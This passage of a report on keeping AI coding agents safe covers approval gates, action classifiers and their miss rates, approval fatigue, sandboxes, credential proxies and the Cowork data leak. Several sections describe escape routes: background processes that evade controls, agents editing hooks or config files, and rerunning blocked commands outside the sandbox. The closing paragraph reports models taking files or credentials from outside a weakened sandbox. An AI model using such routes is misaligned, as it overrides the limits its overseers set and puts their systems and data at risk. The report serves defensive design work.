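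That figure probably understates agreement across the registry, because the review covered every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. If the reviewed tools are typical of their classes, overall agreement would be about 74%. The R1 result is more worrying, since Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 draft labels and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. Some of these differences come from assumptions about who might see a change or who has to reverse it. But an R1 label lets an agent change things without asking, so a company should test the undo before relying on the label.

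### Asking or refusing according to class

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated when a harness would pause if it required approval before every R2, R3 or R4 action. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, one that tests prompt injection and one that simulates customer service, and checked whether each call would have triggered a pause. Their gate included a session guard. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

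Attackers had reached their goal in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could trace the success to a specific action in 29 of those. The gate would have paused all 29. A simple rule requiring approval for every write but no reads would have paused 18. On the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

All 11 of the gate's extra catches depend on treating a web fetch as a possible way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web fetches as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18 actions, the same number as the simple rule, with four fewer requests. Grading the other actions from R0 to R4 therefore made almost no difference to the result.

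The nine extra requests also understate the burden, because most of the harmless runs were customer service tasks, where the two rules triggered requests equally often. All 11 extra catches came from tasks in a simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat program. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, requests rose from 34 to 47, or 38%. A company whose agents mostly browse and chat should expect an increase closer to that.

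Both rules would interrupt people on more than one in five calls in harmless runs. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded actions were private file edits. A coding agent edits files far more often, so it would probably benefit more. The replay covered only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and could not test what people would have decided when asked. Human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so people may still approve an attack after a rule pauses it.

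A harness could instead refuse irreversible actions outright. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call. Each step in that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating action loses points for whatever it cannot restore, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The weakest step sets the score of the whole sequence:

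*reversibility score = lowest score of any step needed to undo the action*

The gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80. If cancelling a booking restores everything except a fee, and the fee lowers the score by 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7, so the agent cannot make it.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom support tasks. The gate raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Scores plausibly fell because customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that isn't allowed to do it can't complete the task. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't establish whether the refusals were justified.

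A company can sometimes change the action's class instead. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an irreversible step, no improvement in the model or its planning can remove the consequences, so the remedy is to change the tools. The example company could replace permanent deletion with a command that archives customer records, and let the agent save emails as drafts for a person to send. Publishing a release would remain R4, because customers can download it immediately.

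## Screening actions before they run

Sent email can't be recalled, so a company that lets its agent send email has to stop bad messages before they leave. It can screen them with a fixed rule, a model that classifies actions, or a person who approves them. A rule uses only conditions written in advance. A classifier can also consider what the user asked for. A person can use everything they know about the company, but only if they read the approval request.

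### What a fixed rule can enforce

A rule gives the same answer every time, and no persuasive text can change it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a program can enforce this way. He considered a monitor that watches each step of a running system and halts the system just before a step that would break the policy. Write *P(σ)* for the monitor's test of a single run *σ*. The policy must then meet three conditions:

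1. Each run counts on its own. A system satisfies the policy exactly when *P(σ)* is true for every run *σ* that it can produce.
2. Nothing that happens later redeems a violation. If *P* is false for an unfinished run, it is false for every continuation of that run.
3. Violations show up in finite time. If *P(σ)* is false, it is already false for some finite opening part of *σ*.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, meaning it requires that some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor can enforce only policies that meet these conditions, but it cannot enforce all of them. For example, it cannot enforce a deadline in seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing.

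Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything. The first file read moves it to a second state, in which any attempt to send halts the run. The example company could use the same rule to stop its agent from emailing outsiders once it has read customer records. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard works in much the same way but adds a list of approved destinations.

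However, the company wants to stop messages that reveal a customer's data, and no monitor of this kind can enforce that exactly. A message reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, but the monitor observes only the run that happened. Researchers have since proved that a monitor that can suppress or insert actions can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class, but it too observes one run at a time. The company therefore has to use a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after a read, which prevents leaks but also blocks harmless messages. Some of the rule's false alarms come from this limit of monitoring, so rewording the rule won't remove them.

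Even an enforceable rule fails if some actions never reach the monitor. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others obscure, and that the rule must cover them all. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them a control would check from each of eight positions. Five routes escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of the five is a background process that keeps running after the command that started it has finished. Kernel-level controls see nearly all activity but do not record the content of messages. These conclusions rest mainly on analysis of the designs, since the experiments tested only four of the 15 routes.

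The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project cannot switch a Claude Code session into auto mode or into the mode that skips permission checks. Without that protection, an agent that can freely edit the project folder might weaken the checks on its own actions.

### Policies with a proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote agent policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their program intercepts each tool call and looks up the relevant facts in the company's own records, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that a customer has agreed. It then applies rules of three types:

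*allow = at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and no rule produces an error*

Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item. A permit covers exchanges in general. Among other requirements, the order must belong to this customer, and the customer must have confirmed this exact exchange. If the order record is missing, the evaluation produces an error and the program denies the call. Rules can also refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it.

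Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the program allows a call only if it satisfies the policy's formal meaning. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no separate proof. The proof does not show that the policy matches what the company wants, that the records are accurate or that every important call passes through the program. The policies for three customer service domains contain 45 rules covering 43 tools. An AI tool drafted them and people corrected them by hand, and the proof would not reveal any mistakes left in them.

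In simulated customer service, five small models made at least 33 changes that the policy forbids when they ran without the guard. With the guard, they made none, as its design guarantees. The models completed 70.9% of tasks when the guard explained its denials, compared with 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second benchmark, the agents had permission to read but not to write, and their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The guard also blocked general shell commands because it could not determine what they would do. This seriously limits coding agents, which do much of their work through the shell.

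Many of the rules developers want are also hard to express as fixed conditions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files in which developers tell Claude Code how to behave. Of the 870 security-related rules in those files, only about 4% to 16% matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. A developer can easily turn "never run npm publish" (a command that releases a package) into a fixed rule. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent because the built-in controls can match commands and file paths but cannot read what a commit contains. Unless the developer writes a script to check for secrets, that rule is only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the file shows that it is unenforced.

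### Why the text of a command is not enough

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which a user asks for a clean rebuild and the agent proposes "make clean && make". The effect of "clean" depends on the Makefile, a file in the project that lists build steps. In one project it deletes old compiled files, and in the other it deletes the source code and the version history. A rule that checks only the text of the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

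Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An agent with no screen caused the harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks. With CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model, the rate was 69.6%, or two fewer tasks.

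Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records what it does. A model then compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores a snapshot. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. When the same model read the full conversation but had no record of effects, it could be strict or lenient but could not tell the harmful and safe versions of a task apart. It let harm through in 17.6% of the tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

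Caper combines prevention and containment, because it screens actions by running them in a sandbox and rolling them back. It can't test a payment or an email this way, because those take effect outside the sandbox. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about the trial run. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until the trial was over.

### How Claude Code's auto mode classifies actions

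Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and uses a classifier to screen only the third. The first tier contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user has chosen to always allow. The second contains edits inside the project folder, which Anthropic leaves unscreened because users can review them through version control. The third contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

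Auto mode ignores any user permission broad enough to let almost anything through. If those permissions still applied, the most dangerous commands would run without the classifier checking them. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice gives an agent the same freedom.

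The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
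|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It can also add misses by clearing actions that were correctly flagged. The trade-off was favorable, since these rates imply that it cleared about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correctly flagged overeager actions.

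The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to keep out persuasive excuses and planted instructions. When Anthropic also included the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When it saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

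Most of the classifier's instructions on consent are strict. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission. The classifier still tends to accept weak evidence of consent. In one kind of miss, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

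The user's consent is harder to trace when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from the user, so every step appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handover, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the second agent reports back, in case something the second agent read has hijacked it.

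Anthropic later hardened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The main change gave the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks included some that Anthropic had seen and a set that Apollo withheld. On the withheld set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the miss rate on the withheld set also started at 12%, it would now be just under 8%, and most of the improvement would have carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

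Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, sends fewer actions to a model because it judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, and OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. Neither number measures how often the reviewer is wrong. A careless reviewer could approve 99% of requests, and so could an accurate one if most requests were harmless.

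### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They measured a miss rate of 81.0%, nearly five times Anthropic's figure of 17%. Their 128 test requests covered four routine jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling a job, restarting a service and removing old build files. Each request states the goal clearly but leaves some doubt about which objects the agent may touch or how much damage a mistake could do.

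The Machine Heart article *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which an agent made 253 changes. Its counts show that 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of those and let 115 through.

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier did not screen. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without screening. The published rates imply that 51 of these edits were unauthorised, and all 51 went through. The classifier screened the other 91 unauthorised changes and missed 64, or 70.3%. Including the unscreened edits raises the miss rate to about 81%.

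These edits were common partly because the test environment sometimes lacked the command an agent would normally use, so the agent got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Real deployments usually have the command installed, so these edits may matter less there. Still, anyone who exempts file edits from screening should check whether any of those files control a live system.

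The larger increase, from 17% to 70%, probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so each had already seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that made it hard to tell which actions were permitted, and they say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. Claude Opus labelled the actions and people verified the labels, but because the requests were ambiguous, reasonable people could disagree about some of them.

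The errors suggest that the classifier responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. According to Machine Heart, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. In high-risk settings, false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. A company whose developers give vague instructions about shared systems should therefore expect a miss rate above 17%, though the later hardening may have reduced misses.

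The classifier also misses harmful actions when tools hide their effects. On the 102 dangerous tasks with disguised tools, Wu and colleagues found that harm still occurred in 62.7% of auto mode's runs. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%, with the same agent and judging models. Neither model was made by Anthropic, so the comparison is better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic ships.

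A screen that judges single actions well may also do little to make whole tasks safer. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested screens for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best one classified 79.9% of 324 individual actions correctly, but when it screened an agent through 45 complete tasks, the number that ended unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. The screen was much less accurate on actions from these tasks, in which the danger depended on details such as a second file with a similar name. An agent also takes many steps in a task, and one missed unsafe action can make the result unsafe.

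Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *StepGuard* that existing models for screening agent actions tend either to block too many harmless actions or to miss too many harmful ones. They trained their own model on sets of runs that start the same way and then diverge, with a harmful action in one run and a safe alternative in another. This teaches the model to judge the action itself, because it can't tell which action is harmful from the tool or the preceding conversation alone.

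### What happens when people approve each action

Claude Code originally relied on people to screen its actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that they approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the rate was 97%. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if only one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A test with known correct answers gives better evidence of whether reviewers are careful.

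Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and the second group may have been quick to approve from the start.

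There are other reasons to expect such a decline. Earlier research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and that they do not always understand the requests they are shown. Of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 involved a prompt that showed a command without revealing what it would do to the user's files. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

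The tester study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers weren't risking their own customers or code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode does worst when danger depends on unclear consent. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the comparison and reported how many dangerous commands each side caught, but didn't give comparable figures for how many harmless commands each blocked. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these weaknesses to explain easily. Willison, who doubts some of Anthropic's other security claims, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

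Anthropic also looked at real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

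This comparison has the realism that the tester study lacks, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag, so flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower the share with serious harm even if the number of harmful sessions stayed the same. A model did the grading, and it could make the same mistakes as the classifier.

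Neither result covers an expert who carefully reviews one important change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans must have been rejected for reasons other than safety, since a safe plan may not be what the user wants. But the difference suggests that people do pay attention when a request is infrequent and describes something they can evaluate.

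Experienced users seem to shift their attention from approval prompts to watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can prevent the next bad action, but it may come too late for one that has already run.

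### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the example company's agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier blocks 83 of the harmful actions and lets 17 through. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct is:

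*correct blocks ÷ all blocks = 83 ÷ (83 + 400) ≈ 17%*

About five in six blocks are therefore mistakes. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, only about 2% of blocks would be correct, even though the classifier would be no worse at judging any given action.

The stricter first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 harmful actions, but it would also raise about 8,500 false alarms. If the company sent every flagged action to a person instead of the second stage, and that person did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, they would stop only about 13 of the 93. The automated second stage would stop 83 and miss the other 10.

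Auto mode returns each block to the agent. After each of the 400 false alarms, the agent tries to find another route, usually without involving a person. If each block went to a developer instead, the developer would soon learn that blocks are usually wrong, which would recreate the conditions for approval fatigue.

Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent. A company therefore has to examine a sample of its blocks to learn whether they prevented harm.

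Missed harmful actions are harder to study because they trigger no alarm. In the example, the classifier allows about 99,500 actions, of which 17 are harmful. That is roughly one in 5,900, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. The company cannot tell from the classifier's output which 17 are harmful, so the limits on what the agent can reach have to apply to every action.

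## Limiting what the agent can reach

Before an agent starts work, someone has to decide which files it can see and change, which credentials it can use, which network addresses it can contact, and how strongly to isolate it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can access any files, credentials and network connections in its environment. A company should therefore assume that its agent will eventually use everything it can access, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

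### Which files the agent can see and change

A sandbox can limit what an agent writes, to prevent damage, and what it reads, to prevent disclosure. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. A separate setting hides the user's other files. The example company has good reason to turn it on, because a rollback can't undo a disclosure.

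Some files inside the project need protection too, because other programs act on them automatically. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs at set moments, such as before each commit. An agent that could edit a hook could get its own code to run later, outside the sandbox. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing Git hooks, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings. Codex goes further and makes the whole folder that holds Git's history read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandboxed command then can't delete the history that the company would need for recovery. But ordinary commits write to the same folder, so committing needs an exception.

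Claude Cowork offers three ways to share a folder with the agent: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Under the third option, the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it. Anthropic also warns about links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. A link inside the shared folder could expose a file outside it unless the software follows the link before checking whether the location is allowed.

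File limits also don't always cover every tool an agent uses. Claude Code's sandbox, much like the one in Codex, covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If a developer blocks reading a file in the sandbox settings, the agent's built-in file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule forbids that too. To sandbox everything together, the company has to run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine, a setup Anthropic also documents.

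### Where credentials live

A credential is safest where the agent can't read it. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase uses the company's secrets to install what the project needs, and OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts. This works only if the agent doesn't need to log in to anything during its task.

When an agent needs to log in to a service, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic, called a proxy, can log in for it. In Claude Code's version, called masking, the sandboxed command receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the real credential and puts the placeholder in its request. The proxy checks that the destination is approved, replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the request on. The command never holds the credential, so it can't leak it. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a similar proxy at the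 security company, which runs agents to find and exploit software flaws.

Masking a credential prevents its theft but not its misuse. If the credential permits deleting customer records, a misled agent can still send a request that deletes them, and the proxy will supply the credential. The credential's permissions therefore matter as much as its location. The example company could give the agent a read-only database account. Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions. The token lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login.

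These protections depend on someone setting them up correctly. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so it restricts only the ones the company names. A developer can mask part of a file by writing a pattern that finds the secret, but if the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, so the company has to trust the proxy with its secrets and the contents of its requests.

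### Which network destinations are open

Codex turns off network access for commands by default. In Claude Code's sandbox, the list of approved sites starts empty, and the harness prompts for a decision when a command needs a site that isn't on it. Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, which checks the requested site against the list. Unless someone turns on decryption, the proxy checks only where data is going, not what it contains.

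Companies can easily misconfigure network access in Codex, because turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate feature that enforces a list of destinations. OpenAI's own network policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A list of approved sites can still let data out. Claude Cowork, for example, sent a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The address that Cowork used to run the model also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on destinations, but it now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function on that site.

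The example company could have the same problem if it approves a public package registry so that its agent can download libraries, because the agent can then also reach the registry's upload function. Keeping the company's publishing credential out of the sandbox stops the agent from releasing software in the company's name. It doesn't stop a leak, because an attacker can plant a key to their own account, as in the Cowork case. An internal copy of the registry that only serves downloads would be safer.

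Anthropic's repair made the limit more precise. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The check has to happen inside the machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to the servers as one from any other customer.

CrowdStrike also blocks all destinations except those an agent needs, such as the service that runs the model. Cowork leaked data through this kind of service, so CrowdStrike overstates the protection when it describes data theft as impossible at this layer. CrowdStrike's proxy adds the credentials itself, which would close the gap if the proxy also rejects any key the agent supplies.

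### How strong the barrier is

File and network limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. The main options for this software differ in how much of the computer the agent shares with other programs.

| Barrier | What it enforces | What has to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The operating system checks each attempt by a command, or by a program it starts, to use a file or the network | The computer's kernel and the rules the harness gives it | Very little delay, but tools outside the sandbox need their own limits |
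| Container | Programs get their own set of files and processes | The host's kernel, which ordinary containers share | A short start-up |
| Virtual machine | Programs run on a separate operating system that sees only what the host shares with it | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | A full start-up, and less visibility from outside |

A flaw in the kernel could let a program out of a process sandbox or an ordinary container, but not by itself out of a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. CrowdStrike acknowledges that its process sandbox, ward, has this limit and never uses it alone. The company runs agents in containers inside a virtual machine on a separate network. It reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, so the claim is hard to assess.

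Even a virtual machine may enforce some of its limits from the inside. Claude Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms, and only two would still work if the agent gained full control of the machine's operating system. Anthropic kept the other four simple because it relies on the outer two.

A strong barrier can also hide what happens behind it. Companies often install security software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic therefore lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. For a company that relies on recovery, the delay gives damage more time to spread before anyone notices.

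### How Anthropic chose between three designs

Anthropic uses a different design for each of its three main agent products, depending largely on who will use them.

| Product | Where code runs | What the agent's code can damage | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | Nobody needs to |
| Claude Code | The developer's computer, with an optional process sandbox | The project folder, and anything else the developer allows | The developer or a classifier |
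| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares | Administrators set limits in advance |

The chat product claude.ai runs code in a container that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer. The container uses gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests to the operating system itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. The agent can do little harm to the user, but it also can't work on a project stored on the user's machine. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another.

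A coding agent needs the developer's files and tools to be useful. Anthropic first let Claude Code read freely and required approval for edits, shell commands and network access. It considered this workable because developers understand commands and already install outside software several times a week. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, so Anthropic added the sandbox and let commands run inside it without asking. This cut permission prompts by 84%, and a larger share of the remaining prompts would concern something outside the sandbox.

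Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to know whether a shell command will delete their files. Asking them to approve it would interrupt them and provide little protection. Anthropic therefore recommends that an administrator set a fixed boundary wherever the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions.

This reasoning is sound for people who can't read commands, but it overestimates people who can. The testers in Anthropic's own study were working on coding tasks, and they still approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. People who are able to judge a command don't always stop to do so. A company whose developers approve hundreds of requests a day should consider a fixed boundary for them as well.

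Cowork's design later became less strict, for practical reasons. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. But any startup failure in the virtual machine made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside, so that the agent could help fix such failures, and kept code execution inside. Anthropic judges the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. That change matters more, because those servers now run like any other software the user has installed, and administrators have to decide which to allow.

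### What other harnesses do by default

Default settings matter because many users never change them. Codex starts with its sandbox on, and Claude Code starts with it off. Anthropic's 84% reduction in permission prompts therefore applies only to developers who turn the sandbox on.

Codex also bases the access it recommends on how hard a bad edit would be to reverse. When it starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control. It recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is, and read-only access otherwise.

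Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Cursor also turned its sandbox on by default, while Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left the choice to the user, as Claude Code does. OpenCode had no sandbox. A harness that has a sandbox does not necessarily have a good one. Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

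Harnesses also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, as it always does on Windows unless the developer runs it inside a Linux environment. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. CrowdStrike's ward stops if it can't load its configuration. Stopping is the better default for an agent that works unattended, because nobody is there to notice that the protection is missing.

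### What went wrong in Anthropic's products

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code, including three that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. Those settings could contain commands to run at startup, so an attacker who wrote the project could act before the question appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

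The mistake in these cases was to trust a file because it was on the developer's own computer; the sandbox was not at fault. Claude Code now limits what project settings can do even after the user has accepted the folder. For instance, a downloaded project's settings can't switch off the file limits.

Anthropic's general lesson from its failures is to be wary of custom components. The hypervisors, gVisor and the standard filter on requests to the kernel all held, but the proxy that Anthropic had built to check Cowork's network traffic failed. This pattern is plausible because standard components have had years of attention from attackers and maintainers, although it comes from one company's experience.

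Standard components can't enforce every limit an agent needs. A hypervisor can isolate a machine, but it can't determine which Anthropic account a file should go to. Any company that connects its agent to particular services will have to write some rules of its own, and its security testers should spend most of their time on those rules.

### When a blocked command can run outside the sandbox

Sandboxes block some legitimate work, so many harnesses provide a way to run commands outside them. In Claude Code, a command that fails in the sandbox returns an error to the model, which may then try to rerun the command without the sandbox. In manual mode the developer is prompted to approve or deny the rerun, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in the mode that skips permission checks the command runs without review.

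Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the developer's choice of whether to allow a blocked command as a benefit of the sandbox, because the developer learns at once that the agent has tried to leave. But the choice also replaces a fixed limit with a screening decision. Suppose the sandbox blocks 100 harmful commands and the agent asks to run each one outside it. If developers screened them no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, about 86 would run. If auto mode's classifier screened them instead and missed them at the rate Anthropic published for overeager actions, 17 would run. If the sandbox allowed no exceptions, none would run this way.

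Old permissions can make the problem worse. If a developer has told Claude Code to always allow a command, the agent can also run it outside the sandbox without asking again. Auto mode ignores the very broad permissions that nearly half of command-line users had granted, but manual mode honors them. A developer with such a permission could turn on the sandbox and never learn that the agent was running commands outside it.

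Repeated requests also wear people down. Zhong and colleagues found that frequent offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox push users to turn the sandbox off entirely. In 41 of the study's 290 incident reports, a sandbox that didn't fit the work contributed to the incident.

Claude Code has a strict mode that ignores requests to leave the sandbox. An administrator can still exempt particular commands, but an exemption often allows more than it appears to. Some tools take their instructions from a file in the project. If the administrator exempts such a tool, the agent can edit the file and then run its own instructions outside the sandbox.

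Giving a sandboxed command access to one more folder or site is usually safer than letting it run outside the sandbox. For Codex, OpenAI suggests rules that allow certain commands to run outside the sandbox, which it considers often better than expanding access broadly. That is reasonable when the alternative is very broad access. But these rules match the opening words of a command, which can reveal little about its effects, as in the "make clean" example.

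Auto mode can now make a narrower kind of exception. The agent lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. An approval opens those sites for that command only. The classifier can still be wrong, but a wrong approval opens only a few sites for a short time, and the file limits stay in place.

### Relying on the model to stay inside

A flaw in a sandbox does no harm if the agent never uses it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

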